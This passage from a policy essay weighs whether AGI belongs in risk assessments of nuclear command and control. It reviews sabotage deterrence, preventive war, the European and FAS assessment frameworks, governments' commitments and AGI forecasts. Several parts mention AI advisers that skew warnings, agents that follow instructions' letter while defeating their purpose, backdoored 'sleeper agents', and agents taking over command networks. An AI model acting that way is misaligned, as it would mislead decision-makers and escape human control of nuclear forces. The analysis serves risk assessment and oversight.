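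The essay does not really address the skewed adviser. It argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, which is probably true. But a leader who acts on a distorted warning is still using his or her own judgement, and has no reason to think anything is wrong. The essay also reports that AI-made fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, though none of them had delegated anything to AI. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

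The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different risks. Someone assessing only the risk of an AI system with launch authority could reasonably give it a low priority. A low priority is harder to justify for the risk of an AI system that shapes what the president believes, because several governments already plan to use AI in warning and decision support.

### A reason to strike first

Superintelligence might also help to cause a nuclear war without any connection to NC3. Even if it didn't exist, one government's belief that another was about to build it could be enough.

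Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages a state might gain. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most respects, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome those weapons too, perhaps by locating every submarine or building an effective missile defence. Superintelligence could lead to either, because its owner could use it to speed up all later military research.

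A government that sees a rival nearing this point may be at the rival's mercy if the rival keeps control of its superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if the rival loses control. Both prospects give the government a reason to act while the project is unfinished. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier examples of this thinking. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

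Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. They argue that MAIM already exists, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. A state that understood this would not try for a monopoly.

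But deterrence by sabotage requires states to be ready to carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list increasingly severe attacks, and the last column of this table adds what each attack might mean for NC3.

| Step | What the attacker does | How it could affect nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads a developer's messages and breaks into staff devices | Little effect, unless the developer also supplies the armed forces |
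| Covert sabotage | Steals a model, spoils its training or makes chips fail | The armed forces find that someone has tampered with a model they use |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables a data centre or its power plant, or deletes code | Power or network failures spread to warning and communications sites |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data centre or its power plant | Sensors detect incoming missiles whose warheads are unknown |
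| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens unrelated assets | Both sides raise the alert level of their nuclear forces |

Covert sabotage could alarm nuclear commanders if the model under attack, or an earlier version of it, is also used in NC3. They would have to decide whether the attacker wanted to slow a commercial project or to blind them before a strike. Cortino and Murphy's concern about intrusions into warning networks applies here, except that the intruder might not know the network was connected to nuclear command.

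A missile strike would be worse. In 2015 Tegmark criticised an American plan to put conventional warheads on two of 24 submarine-launched Trident missiles, because an adversary that saw one coming could not know whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. A ballistic missile aimed at a data centre would create the same uncertainty, and the president would have the same few minutes to resolve it.

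Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they suggest ways to make them less likely. States should explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes one step for another. They should also improve their cyber weapons so that they don't need missiles. Inspections could help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Data centres should be far from cities, as missile silos are. That would save lives in an attack, but it might also make the attack easier to misread, since a missile flying towards a data centre on the Great Plains could appear to be heading for the silos there.

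### Would anyone fight over a data centre?

Rendall and colleagues take preventive war seriously but also give good reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a determined rival. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either starting a war over computing that looks harmless, a point for which they cite a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes matters worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

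RAND's 2025 collection on the AI race and international security includes several views on this question. James Fearon argues, as Rendall and colleagues report, that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. These essays are mainly about deterrence and war, and bear on NC3 only indirectly.

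If Fearon is right, a state with a secure deterrent has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence and less reason to strike. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded worries about a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. This is a fair point about crises, but it does less to explain why a calm government would attack a data centre in peacetime.

AI Frontiers' essay is sceptical about machines launching weapons, but it gives some support to this argument. It lists arms racing first among the ways AI is already making nuclear war more likely. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, roughly 16% of the American total of 3,700, but the essay doubts that any government would accept having 16% of a rival's AI capability. Leaders seem to believe that falling behind in AI means losing everything, whether or not that is true.

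American officials talk this way. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon technology official, rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026 as "unilateral disarmament". It is much less clear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

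### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Much of the argument about preventive war borrows from nuclear history, and Rehman's essay carefully explains where that history misleads. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the evidence. Air sampling will not detect the first superintelligence, and states may not agree that one exists until long after it has begun working.

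The effects of advanced AI could also appear more slowly than those of nuclear weapons. The bomb's effect was obvious at Hiroshima, whereas technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread. Private companies lead AI research, while governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes. A nuclear weapon has no goals, so controlling it means controlling people.

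Slow effects weaken the case for a preventive strike, because a rival that reached superintelligence first might gain little at once. But without a clear threshold for superintelligence, a government might never find the proof that would lead it to attack, or it might attack because of a rumour. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, each side knew that the other had the bomb.

Rehman expects AI to help states hide their weapons as well as find them, for instance with underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. He concludes that AI will probably speed up and distort nuclear deterrence without abolishing it. This is an argument against treating superintelligence as a second atomic bomb, but he still calls for urgent work on the growing connection between AI and nuclear command.

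### Building safeguards before the hazard arrives

Someone who thinks AGI is far off might still want assessors to consider it now, because safeguards for nuclear command take a long time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes eight years from first study to installation, and clear signs of AGI appear three years before AGI arrives. A state that waits for those signs will lack the safeguard for the first five years after AGI arrives.

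There could be even less warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Congress and the certification of military hardware would not speed up to match. Engineers also could not safely rehearse the later stages of the recursion, because a failed test might itself be catastrophic.

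The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) asks policymakers what evidence would change their minds about a risk, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in. It applies these questions to AI and global security as a whole, including the possibility of systems far more powerful than humans. It warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself be risky.

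Oversight can grow slowly. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. This supports the view that preparations have to start early, but it equally supports a narrow scope, because an office with three staff can hardly keep up with the AI the Pentagon uses today.

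Fearon raises a more basic difficulty, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and point out that people once had no idea that viruses existed. That addresses probability, but engineers also need some description of a hazard to design a specific defence against it. A general defence can work with less detail, since people quarantined the sick for centuries before anyone knew what a virus was.

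Some protections for NC3 don't require a theory of superintelligence. Keeping one warning sensor and one communications route free of AI would help against many kinds of failure, and so would drills in which officers work without the software. An assessment limited to narrow AI might also recommend these measures, but the case for requiring them would be weaker if the narrow tools had passed their tests.

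### What American law requires

The United States Congress has accepted part of the argument about timing. *S. 2604*, a Senate bill from July 2025, stated that "the Secretary of Defense shall establish a steering committee on artificial general intelligence". Lawmakers then included a version of this proposal in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 of the act calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and its duties still cover AGI although its name no longer mentions it.

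According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the deadline for setting up the committee was 1 April 2026. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* says the committee's work is to make policy for governing and adopting advanced systems, "including those approaching artificial general intelligence", and for mitigating their risks. The committee must also study where the technology is heading. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the measure, adds in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that this includes timelines for AGI and rivals' progress towards it.

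Congress has ordered a study of AGI, which Mishra and Reiner left out of theirs. As Lawfare points out, the act does not define the term.

The committee's duties cover the whole department, and the summaries do not single out nuclear command. Section 1638 of the previous year's act does deal with nuclear decisions, but it concerns the requirement for a human in the loop. The committee could therefore meet every duty in these summaries without asking what AGI would mean for NC3. Even so, the law requires some of the most senior defence planners to plan for AGI, so it is now harder to argue that the subject is too speculative for them.

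### How large is the omitted risk?

The case for inclusion comes down to a product of three terms:

Omitted risk = P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(nuclear catastrophe through NC3 | AGI) × harm

In an invented example, an assessment covers a period in which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the chance that it leads to a nuclear catastrophe through NC3 is one in 1,000, and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.001 × 100 million, or 30,000 deaths. It would be 300,000 deaths if the chance of catastrophe after AGI arrives were one in 100, and 300 deaths if that chance were one in 100,000.

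Surveys and forecasts provide some evidence for the first term. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. These estimates are opinions, and they have changed quickly.

Scientists can at least model the harm from a nuclear war. Tegmark cites a simulation of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia in which smoke cooled much of the northern hemisphere's main farming regions by about 20°C for two summers. The physics is familiar, though the amount of smoke and the height it would reach are uncertain.

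There is no direct evidence for the middle term, because nobody has put AGI into a nuclear command system. In the same 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but that result is not evidence of whether such a system would have access to warning data, or whether officers would notice that something was wrong. The record of false alarms shows that the chance of accidental nuclear war is above zero even without AGI, though, as Tegmark says, nobody knows what that chance is.

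The formula needs two corrections. Some nuclear risk would exist anyway, so the middle term should count only what AGI adds:

P(catastrophe through NC3 | AGI) − P(catastrophe through NC3 | no AGI)

AGI could reduce nuclear risk, in which case an assessment that left it out would overstate the future danger. Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI might suffer less from the emotions and misperceptions that distort human decisions, and might help to monitor arms control agreements.

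The other correction is for preventive war. The formula counts only futures in which AGI arrives, but a government might attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was close to building AGI. The risk of such a war would belong in the assessment even if AGI turned out to be impossible, so the formula needs a separate term for the chance that fear of a rival's AI causes a nuclear crisis. A sceptic about AGI has no particular reason to set that term at zero.

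Assessors who leave AGI out because they cannot estimate its risk get the same total as if they had estimated it at zero, and their readers may not notice. Including AGI means multiplying guesses, so the exact totals deserve little trust. Narrow assessments also depend on a number nobody can measure, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, but they have good figures for the rest of the calculation.

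The case for the work also depends on how much of the expected loss an assessment could prevent, not just on how large the loss is. If studying AGI would remove 1% of the risk in the first example, it would save 300 lives on average. Assessors should compare that with what the same specialists could achieve by spending those months on launch classifiers.

Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore the danger of AGI, even if it is probably unfounded, because so much is at stake. That reasoning alone would justify including any catastrophe someone can describe. The case for including AGI in NC3 risk assessments is stronger because assessors can study part of the risk now, without knowing when AGI will arrive. They can find out which general-purpose models already supply information to nuclear staffs, and test in exercises whether officers notice when an adviser's recommendations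 are skewed.

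## Two intermediate views: today's general-purpose models, and scope by function

The arguments for excluding AGI and for including it both sort AI by capability. Two other views avoid part of that dispute. One is to assess only the general-purpose models that already exist, because nobody can yet test anything more advanced. The other is to disregard capability and look at a system's job, whether it works inside the command system or outside it.

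Supporters of both views would assess a language model that advises a president on a nuclear strike. They would disagree about a simple program that retaliates automatically, because it is not a general-purpose model but performs the most dangerous function of all. They might also disagree about a language model that writes intelligence summaries for a conventional headquarters, because it is not part of NC3.

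### Assessing the models that exist

Experience with the older software in NC3 is a poor guide to language models. Saltini (2023) starts from this point in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the European Leadership Network. Rule-based programs work well when inputs and outcomes are predictable. Deep learning, which trains many layers of artificial neurons on data, can handle far more complicated tasks, but even its developers struggle to trace how it reaches an answer.

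Most language models use the transformer, a design that can handle an unusually wide range of tasks and improves as developers supply more data. These models also make confident mistakes, and attackers can manipulate them. An assessment of missile-plume classifiers would miss these faults. Engineers can test existing language models now, whereas assessors would have to guess at the faults of AGI.

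Saltini drew on reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing about AI and nuclear decisions, and on two workshops. The second workshop included two table-top exercises with experts from those four countries and the United States. Many players preferred traditional systems to AI for both data analysis and early warning, much like the players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise. Younger players were more willing to trust the AI. Trust also seemed to depend on whether the AI's advice matched what a leader already believed, so a leader inclined to escalate would find a recommendation to escalate more convincing.

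### How the European framework ranks risk

One half of Saltini's framework covers the model's properties, and the other covers the job a state gives the model. The examples in the last column of this table are invented.

| Property | What the assessor asks | Example in a warning centre |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can people understand how the model reached its conclusion? | Officers cannot tell why it rated an attack as likely |
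| Generalisability | How well does it adapt to other tasks and subjects? | A tool for summarising messages can also compare strike options |
| Performance | How well does it do on standard tests? | It sorts routine reports better than the staff do |
| Scalability | How much does it improve with more data and computing power? | Next year's version can do jobs that nobody has assessed |
| Reliability: hallucination | Does it make false statements with confidence? | It reports a radar track that no radar recorded |
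| Reliability: cybersecurity | Can an attacker change its behaviour? | Corrupted training data makes it ignore one launch site |
| Reliability: alignment | Can its operators steer it, and does it act in line with human values? | It favours early launch because its training rewarded that |

Saltini argues that models bring new risks as they grow and improve. A plausible reason is that people give more work to a tool that is usually right.

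Saltini sorts uses of AI into four levels of impact. Monitoring equipment, choosing communication routes and training staff are low-impact uses. Analysing sensor data, defending networks and running logistics are moderate. Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch and identifying targets are high, and autonomous retaliation is very high. The assessor also records how autonomous the system is, from automating a single task to operating without human intervention.

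The same model can therefore be acceptable for one function and dangerous for another. Little harm follows if nobody can explain why a program sent a message by satellite instead of by radio, but a president needs to know why it recommends a strike. Specialised systems can also be high-risk. Saltini gives the example of a state analysing satellite pictures with an opaque image-recognition model that is prone to detecting things that are not there.

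The framework does not yet produce an overall assessment, because Saltini leaves the scoring system for others to develop. The choice of formula could affect the result a good deal. Suppose an assessor scores the model's properties from 1 to 5, the impact of its job from 1 to 4 and its autonomy from 1 to 3, and multiplies the three scores. The scores below are invented.

| System | Model | Impact | Autonomy | Total |
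|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that drafts maintenance schedules | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Simple rule-based program that retaliates by itself | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Language model that reroutes messages by itself | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Language model that suggests courses of action to officers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

If the ban started at a score of 20, it would stop the adviser but allow automatic retaliation. Lowering it to 12 would stop the retaliation program, but would also stop the message router, which has a low-impact job. No threshold can ban the retaliation program and allow the router, because the retaliation program's simplicity lowers its score. The assessor would need a separate rule that forbids automatic retaliation with any kind of software.

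### Where the moratorium would fall

Saltini wants the five states to agree on a moratorium that covers advanced deep-learning models, especially language models. For other AI, she recommends a shared commitment to keep a human in the loop for any launch decision. This commitment would cover the simple retaliation program.

The moratorium's scope within NC3 is less clear. Saltini first limits it to the areas with the highest integration risks, but shortly afterwards calls for a halt to integrating these models into NC3 systems in general. Under the limited version, a language model could still draft maintenance schedules. That version fits the framework better, since grading jobs by impact would serve little purpose if the ban covered all of them.

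The moratorium would last until the models were "entirely interpretable" and developers had solved their technological risks. Saltini reports that research into making deep learning interpretable had produced few results by 2023, so the ban could last for decades. The ban would probably also keep AGI out of the most sensitive jobs, since an AGI built by similar methods would fail the same test. States could adopt this safeguard without agreeing on what AGI is or when it will arrive, but it would not address AI that a rival uses against their nuclear forces.

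### A proposal for the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* is a policy memo on how the US government could assess these risks. Five bodies would write the framework together: STRATCOM, DARPA, the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence policy and programmes, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

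The memo also recommends that DARPA and the digital office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior defence and energy officials that approves military requirements and trade-offs for the nuclear arsenal. The council has no members who specialise in AI. Adding the two organisations would bring the test results to the officials who decide what to build.

The framework would first measure how often a model hallucinates under a wide range of realistic conditions. Public tests would not be enough, since a model may do well on ordinary questions and badly on military data, some of it highly sensitive. Testers would also watch whether operators still checked the model's output when tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, specialists would attack the system and observe how both the software and its operators responded.

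Testing the operators is an important addition to Saltini's list of model properties. A model that errs once in 1,000 answers could be safer than one that errs once in 10,000, if officers check every answer from the first and none from the second.

The memo covers maintenance of the warhead stockpile as well as NC3. Software that models how warheads age carries less operational risk than software for early warning, but a poorly protected model could leak technical data about the weapons.

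One weakness is that STRATCOM would help judge tools it wants to use. The federation has a good reason for including it, which is that STRATCOM knows the operational setting best. Requiring the digital office to approve each tool separately would make the judgement more independent.

### What the two roundtables concluded

The federation also held two meetings on the subject in Washington with the Future of Life Institute. Thirty people attended the first, on 27 February 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), attendees knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. They also thought that much of the existing system was too old to run AI immediately, which left time to set the terms for its use.

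Their most useful recommendation was to compare AI with other ways of getting the same result. For example, a change in doctrine or a simpler technical upgrade might also give a president more time to decide, with less risk. AI could even reduce that time if faster analysis encouraged faster decisions on both sides.

AGI came up only in passing, when participants discussed whether the United States would start a "Manhattan Project" to build it. Some participants worried about autonomous agents taking over the command system, and proposed physically separating networks so that an agent could not spread. Someone also suggested that an agent might take over and prevent a launch. None of this led to a recommendation about AGI.

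More than 60 people attended the second meeting, on 10 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight uses of AI discussed there, from research and maintenance to decision-making and directing forces. Participants saw much less risk in research than in decision support. They described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general certificate of quality would be of little value. They favoured testing each use separately, with the people and the software tested as a team.

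One panellist argued that slowness can be valuable in a nuclear crisis because messages between diplomats and other human contacts leave room for restraint. A test that scored a tool only on speed and accuracy would not measure this benefit.

The federation's policy options after the meeting include "firebreaks" against function creep, the gradual spread of a tool into jobs it was not approved for. With a firebreak in place, a program for sorting maintenance records could not start advising on targets without a new review, new tests and new authorisation. The meeting's broader advice, which is close to setting scope by function, was to specify the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk.

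### How quickly a framework for current models ages

The best objection to covering only today's models is that the list soon goes out of date. Saltini was writing in November 2023, mainly about models that generate text and other content. A background paper for the 2025 roundtable already discussed agents that follow the letter of their instructions while defeating the purpose. It also discussed "sleeper agents", which seem harmless until a hidden trigger planted by an attacker sets them off. The memo's security tests might find such a trigger, but none of its three measures directly checks whether an agent follows its instructions as its operators intended.

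Saltini replies that her framework is "model agnostic" because it consists of questions about a system's properties, which will still apply if another design replaces the transformer. This works quite well for agents, since alignment is already on her list and assessors could give an agent a high score for autonomy without changing the framework.

The same questions apply to every new model, but assessors have to answer them again each time and may have to invent new tests to do so. This is less of a problem for a moratorium than for a list of approved models, because a moratorium excludes a new model until somebody shows that it meets the conditions.

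The reply also makes it harder to justify stopping before AGI, since nothing in Saltini's list of properties restricts it to weaker systems. In a background paper for the 2026 roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace defined general-purpose AI as a range from systems capable of open-ended reasoning to a hypothetical system that far exceeds human intelligence in every field. By that definition, an assessment of "today's general-purpose models" is limited by date rather than by kind of technology. This is a sensible limit for testing, provided that somebody moves the date forward and has fixed in advance what will trigger a new review.

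### Setting scope by function

A president who orders a strike because of a false warning does the same damage whether the warning came from a rule-based program, a language model or a superintelligence. This is the main argument for starting from the decision, regardless of the kind of AI. An assessor lists what could change the warning, the decision or the order, then examines whatever software is involved. Nobody has to define AGI, and old programs stay in the assessment as long as they can do harm.

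Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, applies this reasoning well beyond NC3 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine. He points out that even the fullest official descriptions omit a huge number of conventional sensors, networks and weapons platforms that feed into the nuclear system or could be connected to it. He wants leaders to have all of these examined, along with intelligence tools such as the image-recognition models in Project Maven and language models that staff use to analyse a mission.

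The Pentagon is deliberately building more of these connections. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* is its strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services and using AI to organise the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

The warning satellite calculation shows how a tool outside NC3 can do harm. Suppose a language model at a conventional headquarters wrongly reports that an adversary is dispersing its missiles, and officers conclude that an attack has become 100 times more likely. By that calculation, they will give the next alarm a 50% chance of being real, although the chance is still about 1%. The satellite and its software are working as before, so an assessment of the warning system alone would not reveal the problem.

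The officers might not know that AI had written the report, so Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. He thinks the risk from language models is underestimated, and more immediate than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because government agencies are already trying them out. He also warns that small errors could combine as several AI models pass results to one another, and that agents that can act across networks would be hard to predict or control.

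The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, since nuclear strategy depends on anticipating an adversary in situations that have hardly ever occurred. An assessor who looked only at launch authority would ignore such a tool, but one who worked by function would check whether its predictions affected the strike options in the president's book.

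Sorting by function also makes one factual disagreement less important. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Participants in the federation's meeting seven months earlier had agreed that AI was already in parts of it, mainly early warning and signals processing. The difference may be one of definition, since the federation counts older rule-based programs as "classic AI". An assessor who worked by function would examine a launch detector under either definition.

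The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that aims to turn this approach into specific rules. Specialists will first draw up a list of policies for limiting the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The partners then plan to test these policies for the United States, partly through table-top exercises, and to ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there. The partners consider the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but too abstract to prevent every kind of accident.

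### What governments have promised

The main official commitments on AI and nuclear weapons also define their scope by the AI's function rather than its capability. They differ in how much of the nuclear command chain they cover.

| Commitment | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|
| Paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
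| Biden–Xi understanding, 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| US Strategic Command's testimony to the Senate, March 2025 | Authority and accountability, to which AI remains "subordinate" |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole |

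The 2022 paper has the most useful wording for an assessor because it covers the information behind a decision, though it does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on responsible military AI contained similar wording, but that the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

Section 1638 covers more than the president's order. Under the text the Federation of American Scientists quotes, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the way weapons systems function or through the validation of messages from command authorities. This would apply to a program that checked whether a launch order was genuine, but it is a statement of policy, and the quoted passage sets no test that such a program must pass.

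In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of the command systems themselves, whether or not they contain AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously. Its stated concerns include distorted information and shorter response times, so they are not limited to a machine that launches missiles. The resolution does not define AI and would cover AGI without any change.

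The Assembly cannot enforce such a demand, and the nuclear-armed states did not support it. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against the text, so China must have abstained.

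France and the United Kingdom thus opposed a resolution that quotes their own policy with approval. Their votes do not show that they want machines to launch weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote as consistent with the Trump administration's hostility to international controls on AI, which the US delegation had expressed when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI. Whatever their reasons, these governments have been more willing to make their own promises than to accept outside demands about their whole command systems.

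The latest statement by the three largest nuclear powers does not mention AI. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued the four-point declaration at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Its last point, in the full text published by the Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the nuclear language "modest and non-committal". The dialogue could still cover AI, but the three governments have not committed themselves to discussing it.

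### What a rule about launching leaves out

A promise that humans will make the launch decision has the same weakness as any human-in-the-loop rule, because AI can still shape what the president knows. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered handing over the decision. If so, their understanding may have changed very little. The skewed adviser described earlier, which treats doubtful warnings as near-certain, would fully comply with that understanding. Strategic Command left the same gap in its testimony, where it promised human authority and, in the same passage, AI that will "enable and accelerate" decision-making.

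The reply is that a rule about launching applies the functional approach too narrowly. A government could add rules for the functions that come before the decision, such as requiring the AI-free warning sensor suggested earlier or making officers tell the president which parts of a briefing AI produced. The 2022 paper's wording would support both rules, because each concerns an action that informs a decision.

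It is then hard to know where to stop. If each of the roughly 250 systems in American NC3 drew on four outside sources, and each of those drew on four more, an assessor would have up to 5,000 feeds to check. Shanahan concedes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. A practical assessor would work backwards from what the president and senior commanders see, and spend most time on information that could change their minds quickly. This approach would miss some distant influences. An assessment with a wider scope depends more on such choices, and readers can more easily mistake a partial check for a complete one.

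An assessor who knows what a system does still has to find out how it can fail. The sources disagree about early warning, for example. Participants in the 2025 roundtable considered it a low-stakes use for older kinds of AI but saw more risk with generative AI. Saltini rates sensor analysis as moderate, while the federation's memo puts early warning and decision support among the uses with much higher stakes. Part of the disagreement is about the software, because language models hallucinate, unlike rule-based detectors. Testers need the list of model properties to know which faults to look for.

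General systems cause a further problem because their function is not fixed, and an agent may start new tasks by itself. Unless technical barriers restricted such a system to its declared function, the assessment would have to cover every function it could take on, and the assessor would again need to know how capable the system was.

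## Will general AI enter nuclear command systems during their service life?

Assessors who think general AI needs special treatment have to ask whether it is likely to enter NC3 while the equipment now on order is in use. AGI would have to exist before that equipment is retired, and a government would have to let it into the command system. Forecasters have surveyed experts about when AGI might arrive, but nobody has surveyed them about whether nuclear commanders would admit it. The evidence on that second question has to come from what armed forces buy and what their officials say.

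### How long the new equipment will last

Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM from Cotton, describes the renewal of American nuclear forces as a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that he listed NC3 modernisation and AI integration among the jobs under way at the same time. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that modernising command, communications and early warning will cost $79 billion between 2025 and 2034, about half of the $154 billion total for NC3 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Congressional Research Service (2025) points out that the armed services also have to keep the old systems running while they develop and deploy the new ones.

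Several of the largest replacements are due in the 2030s. According to Hays, a satellite network called Evolved Strategic Satcom should take over protected communications by then. The first of the new airborne command posts should reach its base in Nebraska in the early 2030s, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*. The Air Force expects the aircraft to become operational some years later, so 2035 is a fair estimate of when a typical new component will enter service.

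It is harder to say when such a component will retire, and the best guide is how long its predecessors have lasted. Work on the radars that cover the polar missile routes began in 1957, and upgraded radars still operate at the original sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. The present airborne command post dates from the 1970s. The Minuteman III missile, which is a weapon and not part of NC3, was planned to serve for one decade and has served for nearly six, according to Correll in Defense Daily's *Correll Confident In ‘Graceful Transition’ From Minuteman III To Sentinel*. Individual satellites wear out sooner, but 30 years is a cautious guess for the service life of an aircraft or a radar.

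Hays thinks it likely that the systems now being deployed "may be operating in an era of superintelligence", even if their service lives are shorter than those of the systems they replace. He bases this on how often AI progress has surprised experts, and gives no date or probability. Published forecasts allow a rough estimate, at least for AGI.

### What the forecasters mean by AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the slowest of three prominent forecasts and uses the most demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

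In the survey, which ran in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

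In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed a much earlier date, October 2032, for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour conversation with expert judges and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. This is much less demanding than outperforming strong professionals in every office job, which explains some of the gap between the dates.

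The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027. Its forecasters estimate when AI will equal top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), three of them moved their dates later during 2025, and two, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

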